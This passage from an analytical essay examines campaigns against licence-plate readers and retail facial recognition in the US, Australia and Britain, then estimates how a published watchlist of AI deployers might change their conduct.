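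State governments also intervened. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on 28 August, and that Florida barred plate readers from state highways three days later. El Paso, which had 150 cameras, ended its contract after the Texas order. In July, Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract over who would own the data. An inspector had earlier found that officers investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The police were still negotiating with Flock in September, so their refusal to renew may prove to be a bargaining position.

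### Why the shops did not follow

Companies also buy these cameras. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained records showing that a Texas sheriff's office could search cameras at 173 Lowe's stores around the country and dozens of Home Depot stores in Texas. 404 Media published the records in *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras*. So even after a city cancels its own contract, a distant sheriff may still be able to search a camera in the car park of its Lowe's.

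In September, 56 online creators urged Lowe's and Home Depot to end their partnerships with Flock. The creators have more than 46 million followers between them, according to Tech Times UK's *Influencers With 46M Followers Want Home Depot, Lowe's to Drop Flock* (2026). Lowe's had already faced the letter from 40 organisations, the shareholder proposal and the store protests.

Two months later, Fight for the Future published its scorecard of ten large retailers and found that nine use license plate readers: Target, Walmart, Costco, CVS, Home Depot, Lowe's, Ulta, Meijer and Kroger. Not all of them buy from Flock. Nearly all of the ten ignored the group's questions or answered only in part, so the group relied largely on their privacy notices. Kroger, Home Depot and Meijer mention no limit on how long they keep the data.

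No retailer has announced that it has stopped using the cameras. One could have stopped quietly, but Fight for the Future had good reason to publicise a success before the Christmas shopping season, and the only successes it mentioned were in cities.

Ring came closest to making a concession when it cancelled a planned link with Flock in February 2026, soon after its advertisement. Fight for the Future credits public pressure, while Ring told Fortune that the work would have needed more time and money than expected. The link had never gone live, so Ring lost little by dropping it.

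Retailers have more to lose by giving up the cameras than a town council does. The National Retail Federation, their US trade body, reported that the average number of shoplifting incidents rose by 93% between 2019 and 2023 and by another 18% in 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *Home Depot and Lowe's hidden license plate readers alarm shoppers*. Police in southern California arrested 14 people over 600 thefts from Home Depot stores, with losses of more than $10 million. The trade body has an interest in making theft look serious, and none of these figures shows that plate readers reduce theft. But a manager who believes they do will set c far above Tempe's $80,000.

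Shoppers also have few alternatives. Some wrote on Reddit that they had switched to Ace Hardware or Harbor Freight, but nearly all the big chains on the scorecard use plate readers.

Home Depot says it doesn't give federal law enforcement access to its plate readers, but as Stanley noted, federal agents can get a local force to search Flock's network for them. A class action filed in California in April accuses the company of sharing camera data with law enforcement without proper safeguards. A court could force changes that protests haven't, and campaigners would then have to judge how much they had contributed.

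### Which cities switched vendors

Denver, one of the largest cities to drop Flock, replaced it with Axon, which already supplied its police with body cameras. The mayor had approved a new Flock contract on his own authority the year before. According to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026), the Axon contract bars sharing data with federal authorities and gives other Colorado police forces access only if they accept Denver's standards. It also cuts the time police keep the data from 30 days to 21.

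If the city runs the same number of cameras, it now holds 30% less data at any moment, and outsiders can reach less of it. This is a real change, but it falls far short of ending the tracking. Stanley thought Denver could probably have got the same terms from any vendor, including Flock.

Switching from Flock to a competitor can also make matters worse. Flock has no contract with ICE, although its data has reached federal agents through local police. Motorola has a contract that lets ICE search Motorola's database directly. Motorola and Axon set no limit on how long customers keep the data, and New York's police, who use Motorola, keep theirs for five years. But Axon seems to require an agreement between each pair of departments that share data, and it lets customers store the data on their own computers.

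Longmont, Colorado, also signed with a competitor. Kenosha, Wisconsin, signed a long-term contract with Axon in January, according to FOX6's *Flock out, Axon in*. A Kenosha alderman said nobody there had misused Flock and agreed that the city wanted something with "less controversy". Changing vendors is enough for a city with that aim. 48 Hills reported that at least six cities had moved to Axon over the summer.

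Other cities chose not to replace their cameras. Tempe said it would not look for a replacement, and Englewood, Colorado, rejected a proposal to replace Flock's cameras with Axon's. Albany, California, voted against Motorola's license plate readers three days before its Flock contract ran out. El Paso also required a council vote before the city installs any such cameras again.

Nobody seems to have published the share of departing cities that signed with another vendor, but the available counts give a rough range. Secure Justice recorded about 110 departures in July and August. Six switches to Axon is about 5% of those, which is a minimum because it leaves out other vendors and any switches that reporters missed. The gap between Secure Justice's November total and the Institute for Justice's projected total is about 140 governments. At most, if all of them had switched, the share would be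 28% (140 of 500). That gap also includes pauses and institutions, so the true share is probably closer to 5%. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found only "a handful" that had replaced the cameras at once.

The share may rise, because most of these cities left only a few months ago and a city may need a year to choose and buy a new system. Axon's chief executive told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch to Axon, though the company wouldn't say how much business it had gained.

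### What Flock lost and what it changed

Flock says it is still growing fast. A spokesperson told reporters that new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one, according to TechSpot. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that by the end of the year Flock would have added seven times as many customers as it lost. The company gave no totals for either claim.

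The ten-to-one figure may leave out many departures, because it refers to non-renewals and about two-thirds of the recent decisions in the Institute for Justice's database were early terminations. Flock also gave the figure before most of the departures. About 450 of the 500 came in 2026, so maintaining that ratio would have required some 4,500 new cities, nearly as many as all of Flock's existing police customers. It is still quite possible that the network gained more towns than it lost during the year, in which case the campaign would have slowed the growth of plate tracking but not reversed it.

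Flock changed its product. In August it cut the default period for keeping data from 30 days to seven, promised stricter checks for misuse and let towns limit the types of crime for which outside forces can search their data. It also began requiring officers to enter a case number. Langley said the EFF and the ACLU were "right" about case numbers. He had earlier called the campaigners "terrorists", for which he apologised.

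EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) called the shorter default the most important of these changes, but noted that a town can choose a longer period and that nothing stops Flock from reversing course. According to Stanley, a town needs approval from an elected official or governing body to go beyond seven days, and Flock caps the period at a year. He also doubted that the crime filters would work, because they depend on officers describing their searches honestly.

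Even so, shorter retention may have protected more drivers than the cancellations did. A police force that cuts retention from 30 days to seven holds 77% less data at any moment. If customers are of similar size, the total stored would fall by about 15% if one in five of Flock's police customers made that change, and by 10% if 500 of 5,000 customers left. A vendor under pressure from many of its customers at once can also change the practice of customers that campaigners never contacted, as Clearview did when it closed private companies' accounts.

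### Facial recognition in Australian shops

In June 2022 Choice asked 25 large Australian retailers about facial recognition, read their privacy policies and visited some of their shops. It named three that were using the technology: Bunnings, Kmart and The Good Guys, an electrical goods chain. The Good Guys paused its trial within two weeks. Bunnings and Kmart had stopped by the end of July, after the privacy regulator opened its investigations.

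All three named firms stopped within about six weeks, compared with the 22% of boycotted American companies that gave in. But a regulator with legal powers was involved almost from the start, and pausing during an investigation doesn't commit a company to stopping permanently. Choice found the practice and complained about it, but most of the pressure after that came from the regulator.

The investigations took years. In November 2024 the regulator ruled that Bunnings had collected the sensitive information of everyone who entered 63 of its stores, without consent or proper notice. In September 2025 it found that Kmart had also broken the law at 28 stores, where the company had scanned every customer to catch people making fraudulent refund claims.

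Bunnings appealed, arguing that it needed the system to protect staff from violent repeat offenders. The tribunal accepted that the company could use it for that purpose, but agreed with the regulator that it had not told customers enough. Bunnings can therefore bring the system back with better signs. Choice's campaign paused the scanning for more than three years. Its effect on disclosure will probably last longer, because other chains now know that a regulator can investigate them for relying on a small notice at the door.

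One of the two rulings rejected scanning everybody to prevent refund fraud, while the other allowed scanning to keep known violent offenders away from staff. Campaigners who ask a retailer to give up only the first use are making a smaller demand, and one that a legal ruling supports.

### Facial recognition in British shops

Big Brother Watch has been campaigning on the same subject since at least July 2022, when it attacked Southern Co-op, a chain in the south of England, for using the facial recognition system Facewatch. *Supermarket chain under fire over its use of ‘Orwellian’ facial recognition technology* (Hearing, 2022) covered the complaint. The British data regulator investigated Facewatch, obtained some changes and in 2023 let it continue operating. A British retailer could now cite that decision as legal cover for installing the system.

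The technology has since spread quickly. In January 2026 Sainsbury's was scanning faces in two stores, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s rolls out Facewatch LFR, Tesco gets retrospective with Auror*. By the summer it was scanning faces in more than 55 stores and planned to add another 150 before Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*.

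Tesco, Britain's largest supermarket chain, went further on 30 November with a plan to use facial recognition at 3,000 shops. Big Brother Watch, in the *Daily Mail* (2026), condemned the plan as "daily digital ID checks just to go to the supermarket". That describes Sainsbury's system better than Tesco's, because Sainsbury's uses live facial recognition to compare every face at the door with a list of banned people. In the 40-store trial that Tesco announced in January, trained staff reviewed footage of thefts and serious incidents and ran facial recognition on still images afterwards.

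The distinction may not last. Tesco's supplier, Auror, launched a live facial recognition system in British stores in July (Tarre, 2026, *Auror launches facial recognition tool in UK stores*). It runs on the same platform and uses the crime records that a retailer already keeps there. Once Tesco has the platform in all its stores, adding live recognition would take much less work than starting from nothing. Tesco may have chosen the milder version because of the campaign. If so, Big Brother Watch won a partial concession, though it is unlikely to get credit for it.

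Meanwhile, shoppers are still being wrongly accused. Sainsbury's staff misidentified Warren Rajah and told him to leave, according to Big Brother Watch's *Telegraph* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* reported on a man ordered out of a Home Bargains and a woman whom a Budgens accused of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. The victims struggled to find out whether the shop or the software company was to blame. The OECD's machine-written entry on a Sainsbury's case attributed the error to the system, whereas Big Brother Watch attributed Rajah's misidentification to staff. If the mistake was human, a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented it.

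Managers and campaigners can draw opposite conclusions from the same error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 shops each scan 10,000 people a day and that one scan in a million leads to a false accusation. Across the chain, two innocent people would be accused each day, or more than 700 a year, which is plenty for a newspaper campaign. But each shop would see a mistake only about once every 100 days, so its manager, who deals with thieves every day, would reasonably think the system works well. The number of such stories also grows with the number of cameras, so steady press coverage doesn't show that a campaign is winning.

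Retailers defend the cameras mainly as a way to reduce theft and protect staff. Police in England and Wales recorded more than 516,000 shoplifting offences in 2024, 20% more than the year before, according to Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft*. The statistics office warned that police figures are a poor guide to crime trends, since shops may be reporting more of the thefts that occur. Sainsbury's says that more than 90% of the offenders its system identifies do not return. That figure doesn't show how many would have returned without the cameras, or how many now steal from other shops. Staff safety is the stronger argument, and the one that persuaded the Australian tribunal.

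Big Brother Watch faces a harder task than Choice did. Choice named three early users and referred them to a regulator willing to act. In Britain, the regulator had already let Facewatch continue, more than 125 retailers use it, and ministers want less shoplifting. Under the concession rule, a British supermarket has a large c, a small p and little risk of state action.

### The festivals that said no

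Fight for the Future had an easier target in 2019, when it asked the organisers of large music festivals to rule out facial recognition. With help from musicians and fans, the group collected statements from more than 40 festivals that they would not use the technology. Live Nation, the largest concert promoter, had invested in a face-scanning company the year before, but said it had no plans to use facial recognition at events.

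Hardly any of these festivals were scanning faces, so c was close to zero and they gave up only the option of doing so later. Many of the statements were also about present intentions, which an organiser can change without breaking a promise. Nobody appears to have checked whether all of the festivals kept their word, so the safest conclusion is that the pledges have not visibly failed. They may still have mattered, because a practice is much easier to stop before anyone has paid for the equipment, and a promoter that has publicly ruled something out will probably hesitate before buying it.

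In 2021 a ticketing company owned by AEG, the promoter of Coachella, brought Amazon's palm scanners to Red Rocks, a concert venue in Colorado. Earlier pledges covered only facial recognition at festivals, so they did not apply, and campaigners had to write a new letter. They would have had less to do if their original demand had covered any system that identifies people by their bodies.

### What these case histories cannot show

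Campaigners have won over hundreds of cities but, so far, no large American retailer. The retail campaigns are too few and too recent to show that retailers can't be persuaded. Fight for the Future has concentrated on Lowe's and Home Depot for less than a year. If each had the 22% chance of giving in that boycotted companies had in the 1990s and 2000s, and the two decided independently, there would be a 60% chance that both held out. On the same assumptions, even if all nine retailers on the scorecard had faced an equal campaign, there would be about a one in ten chance that none would give in.

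The city figures have the opposite problem, because they include hundreds of successes but a dozen things happened at once. The council in Sherman, Texas, voted after hearing from residents, but nobody can tell from the vote whether the residents came because of the map, the misuse stories, the governor's order or the news that other cities had left. The trackers make this harder because they list the governments that left and not the thousands that stayed, so researchers can't use them to check whether the cities that stayed had faced the same protests.

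The Flock contracts offer a better way to estimate the campaigns' effect. Many run for a fixed term agreed before the backlash, so their renewal dates have little to do with how angry residents are. A researcher could compare renewal decisions in cities whose contracts expired in September 2026 with those in similar cities whose contracts expired that spring. The difference would measure the effect of everything that changed over the summer. Within each set, comparing cities with and without an active local group would give some idea of how much the campaigners added. The researcher could get most of the dates through public records requests. Retailers' contracts are private, so for Lowe's or Tesco the researcher would have to persuade the company or its vendor to share them.

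## Building a watchlist of AI deployers: a worked estimate

Suppose 200 shops in one country scan customers' faces, and a campaign group publishes a list of the ones it can find. The number of shops where scanning ends for good is

The estimate is 200 deployers multiplied by the share found, the share of those that concede, the share of those still complying after three years, and the share of those that adopt nothing similar.

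In this estimate, the group finds 120 of the 200 shops (0.6), and about 26 of those give in and turn the scanning off (0.22). Three years later about 18 still have it off (0.7), and about 13 of those have brought in nothing similar, such as number-plate cameras (0.7). That is 6.5% of the 200. Only the 0.22 is based on data, from American boycotts that newspapers covered. The other three figures are assumptions.

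Thirteen is an average, and concessions would probably come in blocks, because a chain usually decides for all its shops at once. If the 120 listed shops belong to three chains of 40, and each chain has an independent 22% chance of conceding, there is a 47% chance that none does. With ten chains of 12 shops, that chance falls to 8%.

Some shops would also have dropped the cameras without the list. If 5% of the listed shops would have done so, the list accounts for about 10 shops instead of 13.

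### Which factor matters most

The formula is a product, so raising any factor by 10% raises the result by 10%. But some of the assumed values could be further off than others. The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Factor | Value used | Plausible range | Shops where scanning ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 9 to 19 |
| Concede | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3 to 24 |
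| Still complying after three years | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 7 to 17 |
| Adopt nothing similar | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 9 to 18 |

The concession rate matters most. Its upper end is close to the more generous count of King's boycotts, and its lower end is a guess for a retailer that thinks its cameras prevent a lot of theft. The range for compliance reflects the mixed record of the egg pledges. The range for replacement runs from the highest soy estimate, in which half the gain was lost elsewhere, to the lowest estimate for American cities that replaced Flock with another vendor.

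For hiring software, the share of employers using it that a group can find may matter more. Shops usually have to post a notice about cameras, but Cornell's students found audits at only about 5% of the employers they checked. If a group could find one in ten employers using such software, the same formula would give two employers out of 200.

The list could also affect shops that aren't on it. If 5% of the 80 shops the group missed stop scanning for fear of being listed next, that adds about two shops after the same discounts. The effect could be larger among shops that haven't yet bought the system. Suppose another 100 are considering it, the list deters 10% of them, and 70% of those stay out for three years. That adds seven, though nobody could identify which shops they were. Both figures may be too high, because research on ratings found that unrated firms cut their pollution only in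 heavily regulated industries.

A regulator could change the result more than any of these. A ruling against scanning would apply to all 200 shops, whether or not the group had found them. If half of them stopped, 80% of those kept to it, and 70% of those adopted nothing similar, 56 shops would end scanning. With a one-in-four chance of such a ruling, the expected total rises from 13 to about 24. The regulator might also approve the practice, as the British one in effect did with Facewatch. If approval were as likely as a ruling against scanning, and cut the concession rate to 5%, the expected total would be about 21. A group that can bring a regulator a well-documented complaint should probably do that before it plans a protest.

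### What happened to firms on three older lists

Three long-running lists of companies offer a check on the 0.22, although none of them concerns AI.

Norway invests its oil revenue through the Government Pension Fund Global, which refuses to hold shares in certain companies and publishes their names. *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) found that the fund excluded 189 companies between 2005 and 2021 and readmitted 26, or 14%. All but one of the 26 had done something to earn readmission. The exception was Dongfeng, a Chinese vehicle maker that had supplied Myanmar's military and came off the list after the UN lifted its sanctions. Putting 0.14 into the formula gives eight shops.

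That may be too low for shops, because most of the exclusions were for coal, weapons or tobacco, and a tobacco company can't easily stop selling tobacco. But some of the readmissions may overstate the change, because four of the 28 reasons Berle and colleagues list for them were the sale of a subsidiary, which the buyer may have run just as before.

It's also unclear how much effect the exclusions had. Walmart was excluded in 2006 over its treatment of workers. By the time the fund took it back, it had settled the relevant lawsuits and set up supplier audits, but it was also facing threats of consumer boycotts. Berle and colleagues found that share prices dipped when the fund announced an exclusion and then recovered. Atta-Darkua, in *Three Essays in Asset Management*, found a fall that did not reverse in the short term, and some other investors with ethical concerns also sold. Banerjee (2024)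 found that other companies in an excluded company's sector lost value too, which hints at spillover to firms that nobody had named. These price falls don't show that companies changed their conduct.

The most favourable evidence comes from Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin's *Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, which studied 156 excluded firms and found that after exclusion they had lower carbon emissions for their size and spent more on research and equipment. This is compatible with the low readmission rate, since a coal company can become cleaner without leaving the coal business. But many of the exclusions came in 2016, when the fund began excluding coal producers, and climate policy and cheaper alternatives were putting pressure on power companies in those years anyway.

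The UN Human Rights Office keeps a database of companies involved in Israeli settlements in the occupied Palestinian territory. It named 112 companies in 2020. By September 2025 it had removed 22 of them (20%), according to the office's *Database of all business enterprises* (2025). In 2026 it removed five of 158 companies and added 61, and the financial effect on listed companies was unclear, according to ABC News' *UN adds 61 companies to settlements blacklist over alleged Palestinian rights violations* (2026).

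Burma Campaign UK, a London pressure group, began its "Dirty List" of companies linked to Burma's military government in 2002. By the group's own count, more than 100 companies, including British American Tobacco and P&O Cruises, ended their involvement after being listed. The group dropped the list when Burma's democracy movement stopped calling for targeted sanctions, then revived it in 2018. Burma Campaign UK's *Companies Removed from the Dirty List* has 57 names, and BNI's *Burma Campaign adds 56 companies to Myanmar ‘Dirty List’* reports that the revived list held 172 at one point. The share removed may therefore be around a quarter. But the 2021 military coup drove many foreign companies out of the country whether or not a campaign group had named them.

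Some of these removals were for small changes. Burma Campaign UK welcomed Visa's decision in 2019 to stop promoting a military-owned golf resort, which can't have cost Visa much. The French energy company Engie came off the list after it pulled out of a dam project, a much bigger step.

Judging by the three lists, 14 to 25% of named companies eventually stop the conduct that got them listed. The 0.22 is therefore a reasonable guess at the share of listed firms that will change over several years, but it is probably too high for the share that will change because of the list.

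### Which deployers are likely to respond

The chances below are rough judgements. They cover three years for a firm on a well-publicised list, assuming the demand is to stop the practice and no regulator gets involved.

| Deployer | Chance of conceding | What is most likely to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | 10 to 30% | Residents at council meetings, fear of misuse by other agencies |
| Consumer brands | 10 to 25% | National press coverage |
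| Employers | 5 to 15% | Unions and staff |
| Insurers and landlords | 2 to 10% | Lawsuits, regulators |
| Firms that sell only to other firms | under 5% | A well-known customer |

Public bodies rank first because of the Flock campaign. After a year of exceptional anger, about 500 governments had cancelled or paused contracts, a number equal to only about a tenth of the company's police customers. The rate should be higher in towns with an active local campaign.

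Among consumer brands, the estimate should probably be near 10% for a chain that uses face matching to prevent theft and near 25% for one that uses it for marketing. Either chain would more readily agree to post clearer signs or store face data for less time.

For employers, the low end of the range fits hiring tools, which applicants can't see, and the high end fits software that tracks staff in a workplace with a strong union.

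Patients and tenants can seldom switch insurers or landlords quickly, and they are harmed one at a time, so a watchlist may do more good by helping lawyers find clients with the same complaint. For a company that sells only to other businesses, the entry should also name its best-known customer, because pressure through customers worked against Boise Cascade.

### Rules for entry, reply and removal

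*The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, by the Council on Ethics, describes the Norwegian fund's rules. The Council, an independent advisory body, recommended exclusions, and Norway's central bank decided on them.

| | Dirty List | Norwegian fund (to November 2025) | UN database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Evidence of business with the military, or of links to abuses or environmental destruction | Unacceptable risk of serious ethical breaches, or a banned product | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the firm is involved |
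| Reply | An outside group invited firms to respond in 2008 | Firms accused over their conduct could comment on a draft | Two periods of 60 days, with replies published on request |
| Removal | Names published without dates or reasons | Yearly review, with reasons published | When reliable new evidence arrives |

A watchlist of AI deployers could borrow from all three. Its heading should name a practice, such as "matches shoppers' faces against a list of banned people", rather than a vendor. A town could get off a list of "Flock users" by switching to Axon, without changing what it does. Each entry should still record the vendor, so campaigners can see which one supplies the most shops and press it too.

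The group should list a whole sector but campaign against only a few firms in it, because running a campaign costs much more than adding a row to a table. Listing every retailer above a certain size, as KLD did, avoids penalising honest disclosure and limits displacement. Broad coverage can still strain a budget. The UN office received allegations about 596 companies and had the money to review only 215.

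A plain list is safer than grades that reward written policies. The Council on Ethics found that companies often didn't carry out their strategies, and it began asking for whistleblowing reports and action plans instead. A campaign group can't demand those documents, so it has little reason to score policies.

Every entry needs a date and a schedule for rechecking. The UN Human Rights Office lacks the money to review old entries routinely. Its 2025 list covered involvement at any time since August 2019, so a company that stopped in 2020 and never wrote to the office could still be on it. Checking 200 entries twice a year at two hours each would take 800 hours, about half of one person's working year. A group without that much staff time should publish a shorter list.

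When a firm comes off the list, the group should record what, if anything, replaced the practice. A supermarket might have ended its scanning, handed it to a security contractor or bought number-plate cameras. These records would also supply the factor in the formula that currently has the least evidence behind it.

Firms should see their entry before publication and have a deadline to correct it. About 118 of the companies in the UN's 2025 review were new to the process, and only 68 or so were listed in the database, so a group that publishes every tip would make many mistakes. The UN could still list companies that ignored its letters, which stops firms from blocking an entry by staying silent. It also left out any company that sent reliable proof within the 60 days that it had stopped the activity under review. That gives firms a reason to change quickly, but a campaign group should publish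 those cases too so that people can see its successes.

The removal rules should be public from the start, so that firms know what will get them off the list. Norway's guidelines required the Council on Ethics to publish its routines for reassessing companies and to tell listed companies about them.

Whoever controls a list can stop it. In November 2025 the Norwegian government suspended the Council's power to recommend exclusions, and the Council's new risk assessments are not public. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an expert committee has since proposed that the central bank first try to influence companies as a shareholder and exclude them if that fails, while still publishing the names and reasons. A campaign group doesn't depend on a ministry, but losing its donors or a lawsuit could end its list.

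### Legal threats

A company that objects to its entry can threaten to sue for defamation. In England, a business must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, but the publisher must then prove the statement is true. In the United States, the company usually has to prove it is false. Many American states also let courts dismiss early any suit aimed at silencing public criticism.

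Defending against a lawsuit can cost a small group more than its yearly budget, even if the suit fails. In 2023, the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research on hate speech on the platform. The suit was mainly about how the group had gathered its data, and a federal judge dismissed it in March 2024. Monitors who scrape websites or use leaked passwords can therefore face legal trouble even if everything they publish is accurate.

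The group should word each claim so that it is easy to prove, as in "The chain stated in its privacy notice of 3 May that it uses facial recognition." The company could dispute a claim like "The chain spies on its customers." The group should also keep a dated copy of each source, since a company can edit its privacy notice the day after the group complains.

Requiring a second source for each name would lower the estimate. If 70% of the correct names had one, the share found would fall from 0.6 to 0.42 and the estimate from 13 shops to 9. The extra credibility would make up for that only if it raised the concession rate from 22% to about 31%. That seems optimistic, so the main reason to require a second source is that one wrong name could end the list.
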